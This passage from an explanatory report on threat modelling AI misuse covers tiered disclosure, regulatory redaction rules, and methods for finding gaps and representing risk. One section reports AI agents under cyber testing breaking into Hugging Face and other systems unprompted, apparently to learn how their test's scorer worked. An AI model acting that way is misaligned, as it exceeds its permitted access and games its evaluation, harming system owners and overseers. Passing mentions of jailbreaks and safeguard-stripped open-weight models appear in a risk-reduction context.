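The last question is what the group could undo if it were wrong. It can't recall a document once it has published it, whereas it can still release a withheld one later. The group should also consider whether the harm itself could be reversed, as when a bank repays a defrauded customer, or would be irreversible, as in a pandemic. When the answers to the other questions are uncertain, irreversible harm is a good reason to wait. Waiting also has a downside if attackers already know the pathway, so the group should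 set a date for deciding again.

All of this works better when done early. Officials who heard Wein's briefing in the autumn of 2004 had more than half a year to ask for a less detailed version. They objected only when the journal was about to publish the paper, and by then people would have learned even from a successful objection that it was worth finding.

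## Sharing a threat model with different audiences

A group that finds its threat model too dangerous to publish in full can still share parts of it through tiered disclosure. It writes a version for each audience, with only the detail that audience needs to make its decisions. In the extortion example, a company's managers need to know that dividing their network would halve the losses, but not how the gangs got an AI system to help them.

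### One threat model in four versions

The group can start from the complete threat model and ask what each audience has to decide. For the extortion gangs, the result might look like this:

| Audience | Keeps | Drops |
|---|---|---|
| The public | The kind of gang, the three steps in general terms, total losses with and without AI, the case for dividing networks | Success rates by type of company, test tasks, ways round safeguards |
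| Other developers | The AI abilities that help at each step, signs that an account belongs to a gang, jailbreaks seen so far | Victims' names and weaknesses, customers' personal data, commercial plans |
| Vetted researchers | Success rates for each step, experts' ranges and reasons, test tasks and scoring | Jailbreaks that still work, victims' names |
| The regulator | Everything above, plus unfixed weaknesses, confidential incident reports and the reason for each omission from the other versions | Customers' personal data, unless an investigation needs it |

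The middle two versions contain different kinds of information as well as different amounts of detail. Another developer needs to see a jailbreak to block it, but a researcher checking the estimates doesn't need to see it.

The workshop that Jackson and colleagues reported favoured sharing a risk model's structure more widely than its numbers, which may be more sensitive and less useful in other settings. This suits the extortion case, because gangs already know that they have to get into a network before they can lock its files, but a list of success rates by industry would show them which industries to attack. However, the numbers also contain the mistakes. A reader who sees only the average rates can't discover, for example, that the mixture of weak and strong companies more than doubles the expected losses. The main reason for a researchers' version is that somebody outside the group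 has to see the breakdown.

The group also has to check what readers can work out from the details it leaves in the public version. If that version gives yearly losses of $108m, 375 attempts and a loss of $2m per success, anyone can calculate that 14.4% of attempts succeed. If it also gives the success rates for two of the three steps, readers can calculate the third by division.

### Schemes for deciding who sees what

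The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* (March 2025) sorts information from biological safety tests into three tiers. Developers publish the research question, the general method, the participants' expertise, the main findings and the study's limitations. They share detailed methods and "fully specified threat models" only within trusted networks, which can include government agencies, researchers, other developers and important suppliers. Training data, private datasets and specific weaknesses in a model go only to those who must act on them, such as the developer and sometimes a national security agency. If the threat is very large, the full threat model should stay mostly private even within the trusted network.

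Under these tiers, the public sees test results without the attack pathway needed to interpret them. It might learn that a model correctly answers most questions about failed experiments, but not which step of an attack those answers would help with. A general description of the pathway would often provide that context safely.

The tiers allow a developer to share a weakness more widely after fixing it, or after a set period such as 12 months. Some experts the Forum consulted wanted more openness when a developer claims that its model lacks a dangerous ability, because outsiders need to be able to check the claim. If a model has crossed a threshold, researchers may publish little beyond the overall level of risk. Each choice is reasonable, but together they could help an attacker who follows a developer's reports to notice that one is suddenly much shorter and infer that the new model is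 worth trying.

Many of the experts wanted developers to publish enhancements, the extra training or tools that testers use to bring out a model's full ability, but too few agreed, so enhancements went into the middle tier. As a result, outsiders can't tell whether a low score reflects a weak model or a lack of effort by the testers. The Forum suggests that developers could at least publish how many hours the testers spent, which would help a little.

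The Forum also runs a channel between developers. In March 2025, its member companies signed a voluntary agreement to share information about serious risks. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists the participants as Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They can share information about weaknesses in models, threats to models, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, and recipients may use it only for safety and security. "Threats" here means attempts to break into or manipulate an AI model, so a gang's plan to extort money from a manufacturer would fit better under capabilities, and only if the possible harm was large enough.

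In February 2026, the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reported that members had shared information in all three categories, including collections of jailbreaks. They had also used the agreement to develop guidance and test data for handling biology and cybersecurity requests that could serve good or bad purposes. The Forum planned to try sharing with non-member companies, starting with other frontier developers, and to build more channels with governments. The update gave no figures for how much members had shared or how many weaknesses they had fixed as a result. An attacker turned away by all six companies can still try a model from a seventh, so sharing with more companies probably matters more than refining the existing channel.

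Atanda, Nicotra and colleagues at RAND (2025), in *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity*, describe a procedure for deciding how much of their own centre's findings to withhold. Reviewers score the probability and the impact of misuse on five-point scales adapted from US intelligence standards. They then use a five-by-five grid to place the research in one of four classes: no risk, some risk, major risk or critical risk. Low-risk work goes ahead without restriction. Riskier work may continue, but the researchers withhold sensitive methods or data, and in rare cases they stop the project. Reviews take place before, during and after a project, and an independent body oversees the lead researcher and the managers.

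The repeated reviews are the most useful part for threat modellers, because a harmless outline can become hazardous as the group fills in the steps. The grid is less useful because it measures danger without recording who would benefit from publication, and because reviewers have as little evidence for the probability of misuse as anyone else. Atanda and colleagues also concede that self-regulation can fall short, and their working paper has not been peer reviewed.

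These schemes mostly concern what to disclose and to whom. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien, Ee and colleagues, 2024) focuses on the order in which people are told. It proposes a system modelled on how researchers report software flaws. Anyone who discovers a dangerous AI ability would report it to a government coordinator, who would pass important reports to the agencies and companies able to respond. The aim is to give defenders as much time as possible before the public learns of the ability. In one hypothetical case, a developer finds before release that its model is good at cyberattacks, and the government helps use that ability to defend critical infrastructure.

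Anthropic did something similar with Claude Mythos, except that the company chose which defenders to tell. A public coordinator could include defenders that no developer thought of, such as a small hospital. It would need a threat model to do so, since a report that a model is good at finding software flaws doesn't show whose software is most at risk. O'Brien and colleagues built on the reporting duties in President Biden's executive order, which has since lapsed, and wanted Congress to appoint the coordinator. The experts they interviewed widely agreed that definitions of dangerous capabilities were too vague. As a result, some companies would flood the coordinator with trivial reports to avoid liability, while others would stay silent for fear that the legal protections might not cover their reports.

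### How researchers released the protein-design study

The best worked example of tiered disclosure concerns a weakness in DNA screening. In 2023, Eric Horvitz and Bruce Wittmann of Microsoft and David Baker of the University of Washington used AI to write alternative genetic codes for the toxin ricin. The Tech (2025) reports that they sent the codes to four DNA synthesis companies, and virtually all the codes passed the screening. Horvitz's group took a paper on the work to a workshop that October, where Greg McKelvey, then biosecurity lead at the US National Security Council, told them they probably didn't want to distribute it.

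The researchers worked with the industry on a fix before publicising the problem. In the larger study that followed, they used AI to generate more than 75,000 variants of hazardous proteins, and the screening software did not consistently catch them, according to WBHM's *AI designs for dangerous DNA can slip past biosecurity measures, study shows*. Microsoft's *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (2025) describes how they then developed and deployed updated algorithms. *Science* published the study on 2 October 2025, about two years after McKelvey's warning. The updated software still misses a small fraction of the variants.

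Anyone can read in the published paper that AI-designed sequences could get through screening and that better software catches most of them. The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit organisation based in Geneva, holds the sensitive data and code. IBBIS divides them into tiers by hazard, from fairly safe summaries up to the software itself. A scientist who wants access states their identity, employer and purpose, and biosecurity experts review the request. Successful applicants sign an agreement that limits how they use the material and forbids them to pass it on. Microsoft provided an endowment to pay for the service. Under the arrangement, IBBIS may release material once it is no longer dangerous, and another trusted organisation is to take over if IBBIS closes.

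This order gave defenders most of the benefit before attackers could learn anything. It was possible because a repair existed and a modest number of companies could install it. Publication still carries some risk, since a supplier that hasn't updated its software is now easier to exploit. Suppliers that don't screen at all were never protected. Someone also has to pay for the vetting. At a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Disseminating In Silico and Computational Biological Research* (2025), Jamie Yassif of the Nuclear Threat Initiative said that academics and small start-ups can't afford to run such schemes themselves and that government funders would have to help.

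James Diggans of the DNA manufacturer Twist Bioscience, one of the study's authors, told the same workshop how hard it had been to agree on what to release during the review of an earlier report on the project, *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders* by Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues. Reviewers' opinions varied widely with their own tolerance for risk. The most cautious reviewers tended to have outsized influence, because information was removed until every reviewer was satisfied. Nobody could settle the disagreements by experiment, since that would mean making the proteins to see whether they worked as weapons.

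If each reviewer would object to one in ten of the details in a report, independently of the others, a single reviewer would leave 90% of the details in place. If ten reviewers each had a veto, only about 35% would survive, although the report would be no more dangerous. Real reviewers would agree more often than that, but a group that adds reviewers to be careful will still publish less and less, regardless of how dangerous the report is.

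Diggans called for a shared vocabulary for information hazards and formal norms about which ones are significant. The experience of EvolutionaryScale, which develops AI models of proteins, offers some support for this. Nick Sofroniew, who works there, said the company asked its outside reviewers to concentrate on concrete, immediate risks, and that they agreed fairly easily. However, they were judging a different product, and it is easier to agree when speculative dangers are excluded. A threat-modelling group could ask anyone who objects to a detail to name the threat actor who would gain from it and the step it would help with. The group could then weigh that claim against the detail's value to defenders, instead of deleting every detail that makes someone uneasy.

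### What developers can keep from the public

California's SB 53 lets developers redact their published safety frameworks to protect trade secrets, their own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as those same concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years. The statute doesn't require them to send that text to anyone. The state's Office of Emergency Services does receive summaries of developers' assessments of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, but these summaries are exempt from public records requests. The attorney general, who enforces the law, could presumably demand a redacted passage in a lawsuit, but would first need a reason to suspect it.

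Under the EU's Code of Practice, the regulator sees more than the public does. Signatories give the AI Office their frameworks and a report on each model, without redactions unless national security law requires them. They publish only summaries, and only if these are necessary for assessing or reducing systemic risks. The summaries can leave out anything that would undermine safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. The AI Act requires officials to keep what they receive confidential.

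The two arrangements help readers find different failures. If a developer's threat model for extortion ignored the second step, an official in Brussels who read it could notice the omission. A reader in California might see only a redaction and a sentence about public safety. But the AI Office has limited staff, while anybody can read a Californian framework, including specialists whom no regulator would think to consult. A legislature could combine these advantages by requiring developers to publish a version with labelled redactions and give the regulator the full text.

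Both sets of rules also treat commercial secrets and dangerous information as grounds for withholding the same document, which makes it easier to pass one off as the other. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) addresses both concerns with four levels of disclosure that separate evidence from dangerous capability. At one level, vetted people see sensitive material under agreed terms. At another, researchers announce that the material exists and why it matters, but release it later. The paper compares this approach to that of drug companies, which publish trial protocols, statistical analysis plans and data on side effects, but not how to manufacture the drug. A developer could similarly withhold its test questions while publishing how it chose them, what score would have caused concern and what score the model got. The comparison is limited because drug regulators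 also see the manufacturing details, whereas SB 53 gives Californian officials no routine access of that kind.

### What secrecy costs

Outsiders can't tell whether a secret threat model is careful work or guesswork. A developer whose threat model is weak has as much reason to say that security prevents publication as one whose threat model would be dangerous to publish, and outsiders can't distinguish the two cases from the statement alone.

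*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* roughly measures how little developers publish. Researchers at SaferAI scored twelve companies on whether they use risk models for every risk they identify and publish those models with dangerous details redacted. Meta and xAI scored 50%, while Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Nvidia scored 25%. G42, Amazon, Magic, Naver and Cohere scored 10%, and Microsoft scored zero. No company published estimates of probability and severity for its risk models.

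The criterion gave credit for redacted models, so the need to hide dangerous details explains only part of these results. A company could have described its threat actors and the order of the steps in general terms without helping an attacker. Some low scores may have innocent explanations, because the researchers read only the frameworks and gave no credit for internal work or other publications. They also assessed Anthropic's May 2025 policy, which the company has since replaced.

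A published threat model doesn't show that a company acts on it. xAI shared the top score for published risk models but came last of the twelve companies for mitigation commitments, with 5%. Microsoft, which had published no risk models, came third on mitigation with 28%. These scores also measure what companies promise, not what they do. xAI released Grok 4 without the safety report its framework had led people to expect. The researchers conclude that, without independent audits, outsiders can't distinguish a company that does strong internal work but has sparse documents from one that makes detailed promises but follows through poorly.

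### Safe harbours, neutral bodies and cleared auditors

Developers also have a legal reason not to share threat models. If a company describes a dangerous pathway before anyone has found a way to block it, the description may be used as evidence against the company after an attack. Participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop suggested safe harbours to protect people who disclose a risk in good faith. The Frontier Model Forum similarly warns that companies will share less if joining a voluntary scheme exposes them to penalties or triggers a duty to report.

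The Forum represents companies that would benefit from such protection, but the incentive it describes is real. If the safe harbour protects only the disclosure, a prosecutor can't use a company's warning against it but can still prove negligence with other evidence. If it also protects the disclosed conduct, a developer could report a weakness, leave it unfixed and escape liability. A sensible rule would protect only the disclosure, and only if the developer starts a repair by an agreed date.

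The workshop participants also wanted a trusted organisation, separate from government and industry, to receive sensitive reports. Their example was NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, which grew out of companies' reluctance to give safety data directly to regulators. Pilots, air traffic controllers and others report mistakes to NASA, whose staff remove the names before sharing the lessons. The Federal Aviation Administration generally doesn't penalise an unintentional violation if the person reported it promptly, though this protection excludes accidents and crimes. NASA is a government agency, so the example suggests that the organisation receiving reports can be part of government as long as it can't punish the people who report.

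Anonymity would be harder to preserve in AI than in aviation. There are many thousands of pilots, but only a handful of companies have the most advanced models, and a description of an unusual ability could easily reveal which company it came from. An AI reporting body would therefore have to rely on confidentiality, with strict limits on when regulators could see a report. It might work better for individual employees and outside testers, who are more numerous and often know about problems that the companies would prefer not to report.

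Auditors with security clearance are meant to verify threat models that stay secret. The workshop participants suggested giving organisations different levels of detail according to their security clearance and legal mandate. For nuclear and some biological threats, an auditor would need government clearance, which can take months to get and which few people with the right knowledge have. For extortion, a confidentiality agreement would usually be enough.

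The auditor would compare the full threat model with the public version and publish a short statement on whether the hidden details support the public conclusions and whether the developer's reason for each redaction is valid. In the extortion case, the auditor could report having seen the success rates by industry, and state that publishing them would help gangs choose victims and that the average in the public version understates the losses. This would alert readers to the error without revealing which companies are vulnerable.

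## Checking a threat model for gaps

An auditor can confirm that a group built its threat model honestly and reasoned carefully, yet still miss a pathway that the model omits. The group can look for such gaps in several ways, but none of these methods can show that no gaps remain.

### Why nobody can prove completeness

Engineers can come fairly close to a complete list of failures for a nuclear reactor, because they know its parts and how each can break. Jackson and colleagues point out that this doesn't hold for the most advanced AI systems, which have general abilities and work in open-ended surroundings. Nobody has a list of everything a person could do with such a system, so nobody can pick out all the harmful uses. Jackson and colleagues find that coverage is only partial even in cybersecurity, which has mature shared catalogues of attack techniques.

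Attackers also adapt to defences, whereas a valve wears out at the same rate whatever the engineers write down. If companies divide their networks, some extortion gangs will look for a way to make money that doesn't depend on reaching the important systems. A threat model that covered every serious pathway in January could have gaps by June because companies acted on it.

Past experience is a poor guide to what a threat model is missing. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) argues that the central limitation of current risk analysis is the inability to fill in the set of possible catastrophes, and that the "Lucretius problem", the tendency to infer future risks only from past ones, makes it worse. A group can prove that its threat model is incomplete by finding one missing pathway, but no amount of searching can prove that the model is complete.

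### What an incomplete set can support

The expected harm from a set of pathways is the sum of the expected harm from each, so an incomplete set gives a lower bound on the risk. Participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop thought that many current methods produce only lower bounds, and that nobody has an objective test of whether a set of scenarios is sufficient.

An incomplete set of pathways can justify calling an AI system too dangerous, but not calling it safe. Suppose a regulator will tolerate a system only if gangs using it cause less than $150m of harm a year. The extortion model gives $108m, so the regulator approves the system. But the group left out gangs that copy a company's files and threaten to publish them, which costs companies another $50m. The total is really $158m, so the regulator should have refused. If the limit had been $100m, the gap would have made no difference,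 because the known pathway alone exceeded it.

This reasoning assumes that the estimates for the known pathways aren't too high. SaferAI's cyber models, for instance, assume that attackers get past every safeguard and that defenders never respond, which could make the total too high even if several pathways are missing.

Ranking mitigations is less demanding. In the extortion example, dividing networks saves $54m a year and the safeguard in the AI system saves $50.4m. A regulator can learn that both are worth considering without knowing every other crime the gangs might commit, but a missing pathway could change their order. If the group had also missed a $20m fraud with false invoices, which the safeguard would halve and divided networks wouldn't affect, the safeguard would save $60.4m and rank first. A few missing pathways may not change a ranking with a wide margin, but the margin here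 is only $3.6m.

### Comparing with risk catalogues

The easiest check is to compare the threat model with a list that others compiled. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) describes one such list, an MIT catalogue whose March 2026 version collects 1,725 risks from 74 published frameworks. The catalogue classifies risks by whether a person or an AI system causes the harm, whether the harm is intentional, and whether it occurs before or after release. It also groups them into seven domains by type of harm. The malicious-use domain covers influence campaigns and surveillance, cyberattacks and weapons, and fraud and targeted manipulation.

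A group can mark each entry as covered, left out for a stated reason, or missing. It should also check entries outside the misuse domain, since a weakness listed under security or privacy may be a step in an attack.

The catalogue records risks that people have written about, so it has little on those the literature neglects. Only 7% of the frameworks mention risks from several AI systems interacting. About one entry in seven could not be classified by cause, often because the original description was too vague. These entries won't help anyone find a missing step in a threat model.

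Koessler and Schuett (2023), in *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, strongly recommended catalogues to AI developers but warned that they will most likely miss some risks. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, paraphrase the warning by saying that a catalogue may convey "a misleading sense of completeness". This danger probably grows with the length of the list, because a group that has checked 1,725 entries will feel that it has finished.

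Koessler and Schuett advise keeping at least two classifications that divide the risks differently. A grid also helps, because its empty cells make gaps visible. Koessler and Schuett describe one in which Google DeepMind researchers arranged published accounts of AI catastrophes by technical cause and path to disaster. Two combinations had no accounts, and both involved several AI systems interacting. A group modelling misuse could set threat actors against targets in the same way. If the group then drops most of the combinations, as SaferAI's cyber team did, it should keep a record of the rejected ones, because some will become realistic as AI improves.

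### Searching one aspect at a time

Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, accept that nobody can list every way AI could cause harm, and propose a systematic way to sample the possibilities. They start from the features of the AI system and its surroundings, which they sort into four kinds of "aspect":

- capabilities, or what the system can do
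- domain knowledge, such as expertise in psychology or software flaws
- affordances, or what its set-up allows it to reach, including tools and other programs
- impact domains, the parts of society or nature where the harm would fall

Each category divides into narrower headings, down to individual hazards. The assessor takes each aspect in turn and supposes that it has reached its highest plausible level while everything else stays fixed. Wisakanto and colleagues call this bottleneck analysis, although "bottleneck" here doesn't mean a step at which most attackers fail. In the extortion case, the assessor might leave the AI system's hacking skill as it is but suppose that the system can send messages without a person approving each one. A gang could then bargain with hundreds of victims at once. The three-step model omits this bargaining because it ends when the gang locks the files.

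The assessor also asks what harm would follow if the system did its task very well, and if it did the task badly. Finally, the assessor combines aspects and looks for dangers that none has alone, such as an AI agent that operates a biological design tool for a novice.

The method favours breadth over depth. Wisakanto and colleagues defend this by preferring "a mediocre answer to the right question" to an excellent answer to the wrong one. That is reasonable for a gap check, since the group can study any new pathway closely afterwards. But the quality of the search depends on the assessors, who are supposed to add hazards specific to their own system to the examples under the lowest headings. If they skip this step, they are only checking against another catalogue. For risks that nobody has thought of, Wisakanto and colleagues advise leaving an ample buffer in the estimate, though nobody knows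 how large it should be.

### Comparing with real incidents

Real attacks can reveal pathways that specialists thought too ordinary to model. Homeland Security News Wire's *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* draws on interviews with 27 former members of Boko Haram, an armed group in Nigeria. They said the group had used leading AI systems to learn to use captured weapons, study failed attacks and improve its security. None of these uses appears under the biological, chemical or cyber headings that dominate developers' threat models.

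Former fighters may misremember or exaggerate, and their accounts are hard to check. But the same article reports that in November 2026 the US Government Accountability Office got viable plans for terrorist attacks from four leading chatbots, which at least shows the help was available. The article says the known cases have not reached the scale of a catastrophe. An opinion piece in Breaking Defense (2026) describes how they might build up to one. Militants who learn to operate one captured weapon could win more fights and capture more weapons, which AI could also help them use. A threat model that covers each request separately would leave out that loop.

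Ziosi and colleagues note that many AI incident databases depend on voluntary reports, so they may favour events that attracted attention over those that were most likely or most harmful. An incident that fits no pathway still reveals a gap in the threat model, but a group should not dismiss a pathway just because the records contain no matching incident.

### Imagining that the attack has happened

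In a pre-mortem, a team supposes that a disaster has already occurred and explains how it happened. This resembles tracing a pathway backwards, except that the team also assumes its own precautions failed. That assumption gives members who had kept quiet about a weak precaution a reason to mention it.

In October 2026, Harvard's Belfer Center published a pre-mortem of a major AI-assisted terrorist attack. Stephen Casper, a computer scientist and co-author, explained in the Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* that the attack had to cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, thresholds the researchers took from recent AI laws. They hoped to help prevent such an attack or, if one happened, to speed up an informed discussion about preventing another.

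Casper predicted that the attack would probably be biological, chemical or cyber, and that the AI would probably be either a closed model with poor safeguards or an open-weight one. He thought that developers who use every available safeguard can make a closed model very secure, though not perfectly so. By contrast, a search of Hugging Face returns about 15,000 open-weight models that users have altered to stop them refusing harmful requests.

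The prediction about the type of model is more useful for finding gaps. A group that traced every pathway through a well-guarded closed model should trace them again through a badly guarded one. The prediction about the type of attack adds less, because Casper based it on what companies and government institutes already test for. Boko Haram's use of AI falls outside those categories. The researchers also left out unintended disasters by defining the event as terrorism.

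### Estimating how many pathways are missing

Software engineers sometimes estimate how many faults a program still contains by having two teams inspect it separately and comparing the faults they find. Biologists use the same arithmetic to estimate how many fish are in a lake.

Suppose two teams look for ways to misuse an AI system. Team A finds 20 pathways, Team B finds 15, and 10 are on both lists. Team A therefore found 10 of Team B's 15, or two-thirds. If Team A is equally good at finding the pathways that Team B missed, its 20 are two-thirds of all that exist:

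*estimated total = 20 × 15 / 10 = 30*

Together the teams know 20 + 15 − 10 = 25 pathways, so about five remain undiscovered.

The estimate depends on the teams searching independently, and in AI safety they rarely do. They have read the same papers, checked the same catalogues and perhaps asked the same chatbot for ideas, so they find many of the same pathways. This overlap makes each team's search look more thorough than it was. Suppose eight of the 10 shared pathways came from one well-known report. Without those eight, Team A found 12 pathways and Team B found seven, with two in common. The estimate for this group is 12 × 7 / 2 = 42, and adding back the eight gives 50. The teams know 25 of these, so half are missing, compared with a sixth in the simple calculation.

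Some pathways are also easier to find than others, and both teams tend to find the obvious ones, which again makes the estimated total too low. If the teams divide the work, with one studying biology and the other cyberattacks, they will find hardly any of the same pathways and the estimate will be too high. When the counts are small, a slight change in the overlap can also shift the estimate considerably. With eight shared pathways instead of 10, the total would be 37.5.

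Even an exact count of the undiscovered pathways would not measure the danger, since the five missing ones might all be trivial or might include the worst one. The estimate is most useful as a warning. If two teams given the same task find few of the same pathways, neither has searched enough. A large overlap is reassuring only if the teams had different training and sources.

### A break-in without a malicious user

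In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for cyber ability broke into Hugging Face, although no malicious user had asked them to. METR later investigated and reported that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part, and that they seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test's scorer worked.

A threat model limited to misuse therefore had no place for the break-in at Hugging Face. That limit may be fair, but a regulator who took the model's total as the whole cyber risk from AI would have been wrong. The break-in was also not an isolated event. According to Harvard Gazette, AI agents from four developers, including OpenAI, broke into hundreds of systems belonging to companies and governments in Australia and the United States that year.

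Some of the checks would have caught the omission. MIT's classification by cause includes harm caused by an AI system and harm that occurs before release, and a group considering either category should have asked what could happen during a test. Wisakanto and colleagues include harmful coordination between AI agents in their list of things to examine. More than a year before the break-in, they criticised developers' safety frameworks for focusing on misuse and a few technical abilities while overlooking interactions between AI systems.

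Other checks would have missed the event. Two teams that both looked only for malicious users could have produced identical lists, and the formula would have given an estimate of zero missing entries. A pre-mortem of a terrorist attack would have excluded the event by definition. Comparison with past incidents would have helped only after similar incidents had occurred.

Analysing misuse separately from unintended harms still makes sense, but only if someone also analyses the unintended harms and the two analyses are compared. A simple test is to ask whether each pathway could occur without anyone intending it. Many of the defences would be the same. For example, a segmented network slows an intruder whether or not a person sent it.

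The break-in also matters for misuse, because a criminal could try to do on purpose what the agents did during a test. Casper thinks that models not much more powerful than those of mid-2026 might be enough for swarms of agents to carry out large attacks on important infrastructure or companies. Any threat model that assumes the number of people in a gang limits its attempts should be checked against that possibility.

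### Risks without an owner

A group may know about a risk and still leave it out of its threat model because nobody wants responsibility for it. Future of Being Human's *Orphan risks at the frontier of artificial intelligence* compares safety and compliance documents that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta published between 2023 and 2026. It argues that a risk tends to stay in a company's own framework if it is measurable, auditable and severe enough, and if managing it doesn't put the company at a competitive disadvantage.

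Persuasion is its main example. Alongside cyberattacks and weapons, OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, tracked the danger that models could change people's beliefs. OpenAI dropped this danger from the second version, in April 2025, because that version covered only harms on the scale of thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars. In May 2026, much the same risk returned as "harmful manipulation" in a document OpenAI wrote to meet Californian and European requirements. There is little sign that the danger had suddenly grown in the meantime.

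The author rewrote a draft by Anthropic's Fable 5, which is awkward in a comparison that includes Anthropic, but anyone can check the dates and categories in public documents. OpenAI replied that it would handle persuasion through its usage policies and misuse investigations. Responsibility for the risk was therefore still assigned in some form, but there was no longer a published threshold or a commitment to act when a model reached it.

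Conventional attacks of the kind Boko Haram described could easily be missed in the same way. Each is far below OpenAI's level of severity, and the harm builds up over many small events. The remedy is to list the organisation that is supposed to block each pathway beside that pathway in the threat model. If no organisation is listed, there is a gap, however well the pathway is described. A regulator is better placed than a developer to fill it, since the responsible organisation may be a bank, a police force or the regulator itself.

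### When to stop and when to start again

A group can always search longer, so it needs a rule for stopping. A sensible rule is to bring in people who haven't worked on the threat model and stop when they complete a full round of searching without finding a pathway that would change a decision. In the extortion example, if the newcomers find a crime that costs companies $1m a year, dividing networks is still the better choice and the group can stop. If they find the $20m invoice fraud, the order of the mitigations changes and the search should continue. For biological attacks the group should be slower to stop, because one missing pathway could outweigh all the others.

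The rule works for choosing mitigations, but it doesn't make the threat model a proof of safety, however long the search lasted. The group should present the total as a lower bound on the risk, given its estimates. Ziosi and colleagues recommend recording the scope, assumptions, search methods and every later change. The next group can then look where nobody has looked yet, and outside reviewers can do the same with whatever parts of the record aren't secret.

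Participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop did not agree on how often to revise a risk model, but they generally thought that new evidence should trigger a revision, not the calendar alone. They gave four examples of triggers:

- the release of a much more capable AI model
- a documented attack campaign of a new kind
- the results of a new capability test
- the failure of a core assumption

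A fixed schedule for reviewing a threat model may be too slow when AI is advancing quickly and wasteful when nothing has changed. A group can instead review the model when relevant events occur, but it might miss one, so it also needs a deadline for the next review. Koessler and Schuett suggest reviewing risk catalogues every three or six months, which seems about right for threat models too.

Triggers work best when the group ties them to assumptions it has written down. The extortion model assumes that each gang with AI makes 15 attempts a year, so the group should reopen it if police report gangs making 40. If a threat model relies on restricted access to the best AI systems, the trigger is the release of an open-weight model of similar ability. Casper estimates that open-weight models usually take about six months to catch up, and in October he expected one to match the cyber skills of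 Mythos 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol by around Christmas. Somebody has to watch for that release, and they need access to incident reports and usage records and the authority to reconvene the group.

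## Choosing a method when experts disagree

Two groups that know about the same pathways can reach different conclusions about the risk because they use different methods to represent it. SaferAI's cyber models follow one scenario at a time and multiply the success rates of its steps. This is easy to understand, but a few scenarios have to represent many others. Researchers have proposed several alternatives, mostly borrowed from engineering, and each has its own weaknesses.

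### The rival methods

A fault tree starts with the harm and works backwards, like Schneier's attack tree. Causes meet at an AND gate if the harm needs all of them, or at an OR gate if any one is enough. In the voice-cloning fraud, the company loses its money if the clerk believes the call and the bank releases the transfer without ringing back. A minimal cut set is a combination of events that is just enough to cause the harm, so preventing any one of them breaks the combination. An event tree works forwards from a starting event and branches wherever a defence succeeds or fails. Nuclear engineers use fault trees to estimate the probability that each defence in an event tree fails.

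Both kinds of tree assume that analysts can list the possible failures in advance. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026), an earlier paper that Jackson led, also argues that a fault tree's fixed structure is poorly suited to AI systems that keep changing. A group can redraw its tree, but only if somebody notices that the old one is out of date.

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) looks for accidents that can happen even when no part breaks. *From Silos to Systems* (2024) attributes the method to Leveson and Thomas. The analyst describes a system as a set of controllers that give instructions and receive feedback, then asks how each instruction could be unsafe. A controller might fail to give an instruction, give it when it would do harm, give it at the wrong time or stop it too soon. Under the bank's ring-back rule, an employee could forget to ring, ring after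 releasing the money, or ring a number that the fraudster supplied. In the last case the employee has followed the rule and the telephone works, so a list of failures could easily omit the problem.

Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, applied the method to a published safety argument about keeping an AI system under control. The analysis found causes that less structured methods may miss, and Mylius suggests using STPA alongside existing methods or to check their coverage. That seems the right role for it in modelling misuse too, because STPA gives no probabilities and describes the defenders' controls much better than the attacker's plans. According to *From Silos to Systems*, engineers have traditionally used STPA where everybody agrees on what is unsafe, such as an aircraft crash. People agree that an epidemic is unsafe but may disagree about whether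 an AI system that answers a student's questions about pathogens is.

A Bayesian network represents a risk as a set of variables, called nodes, with arrows showing which variables influence which. Each node has several possible states, and a table gives their probabilities for every combination of states of the nodes that influence it. When an analyst enters evidence at one node, the software updates the probabilities at the others. An analyst can also start from a harmful outcome and work back to its likely causes. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* proposes using such networks to judge how close a cyber risk is to an intolerable level, and uses phishing as an example. One node, the increase in phishing attacks due to AI, has four states, and the influences on it might include the availability of offensive AI tools and the effectiveness of phishing detection.

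The number of probabilities these networks need grows quickly. A yes-or-no node with ten yes-or-no influences needs 1,024, one for each combination of influences. Standard networks also can't contain loops, so they can't directly show attackers and defenders responding to each other. The paper argues for them over Monte Carlo simulation partly because simulation typically needs historical data, but this contrast is overdrawn. SaferAI ran its simulations on experts' estimates, and Touzet and colleagues list simulation among the remedies for scarce data. Building a Bayesian network requires the same missing numbers, which usually come from the same experts.

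A safety case, the structured argument that a system is safe enough, divides one large claim into smaller ones and offers evidence for each. High confidence is hard to achieve this way, because if a case rests on ten independent claims, each 95% likely to be true, the chance that all ten are true is only about 60%. Touzet and colleagues add that people who write safety cases often replace a claim they can't test with a related one they can, so the argument may no longer describe how an attack would happen. They also cite Leveson, who thought that people who set out to prove a system safe tend to disregard evidence that it isn't, and that they would do better to try to show that it is unsafe.

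Ziosi and colleagues doubt whether safety cases suit the most advanced AI, because engineers designed them for mature technologies with well-understood hazards. But unlike a tree or network, a safety case requires a developer to explain why it thinks a release is justified. It works best when a separate threat model supplies the evidence about attackers.

### One pathway in two forms

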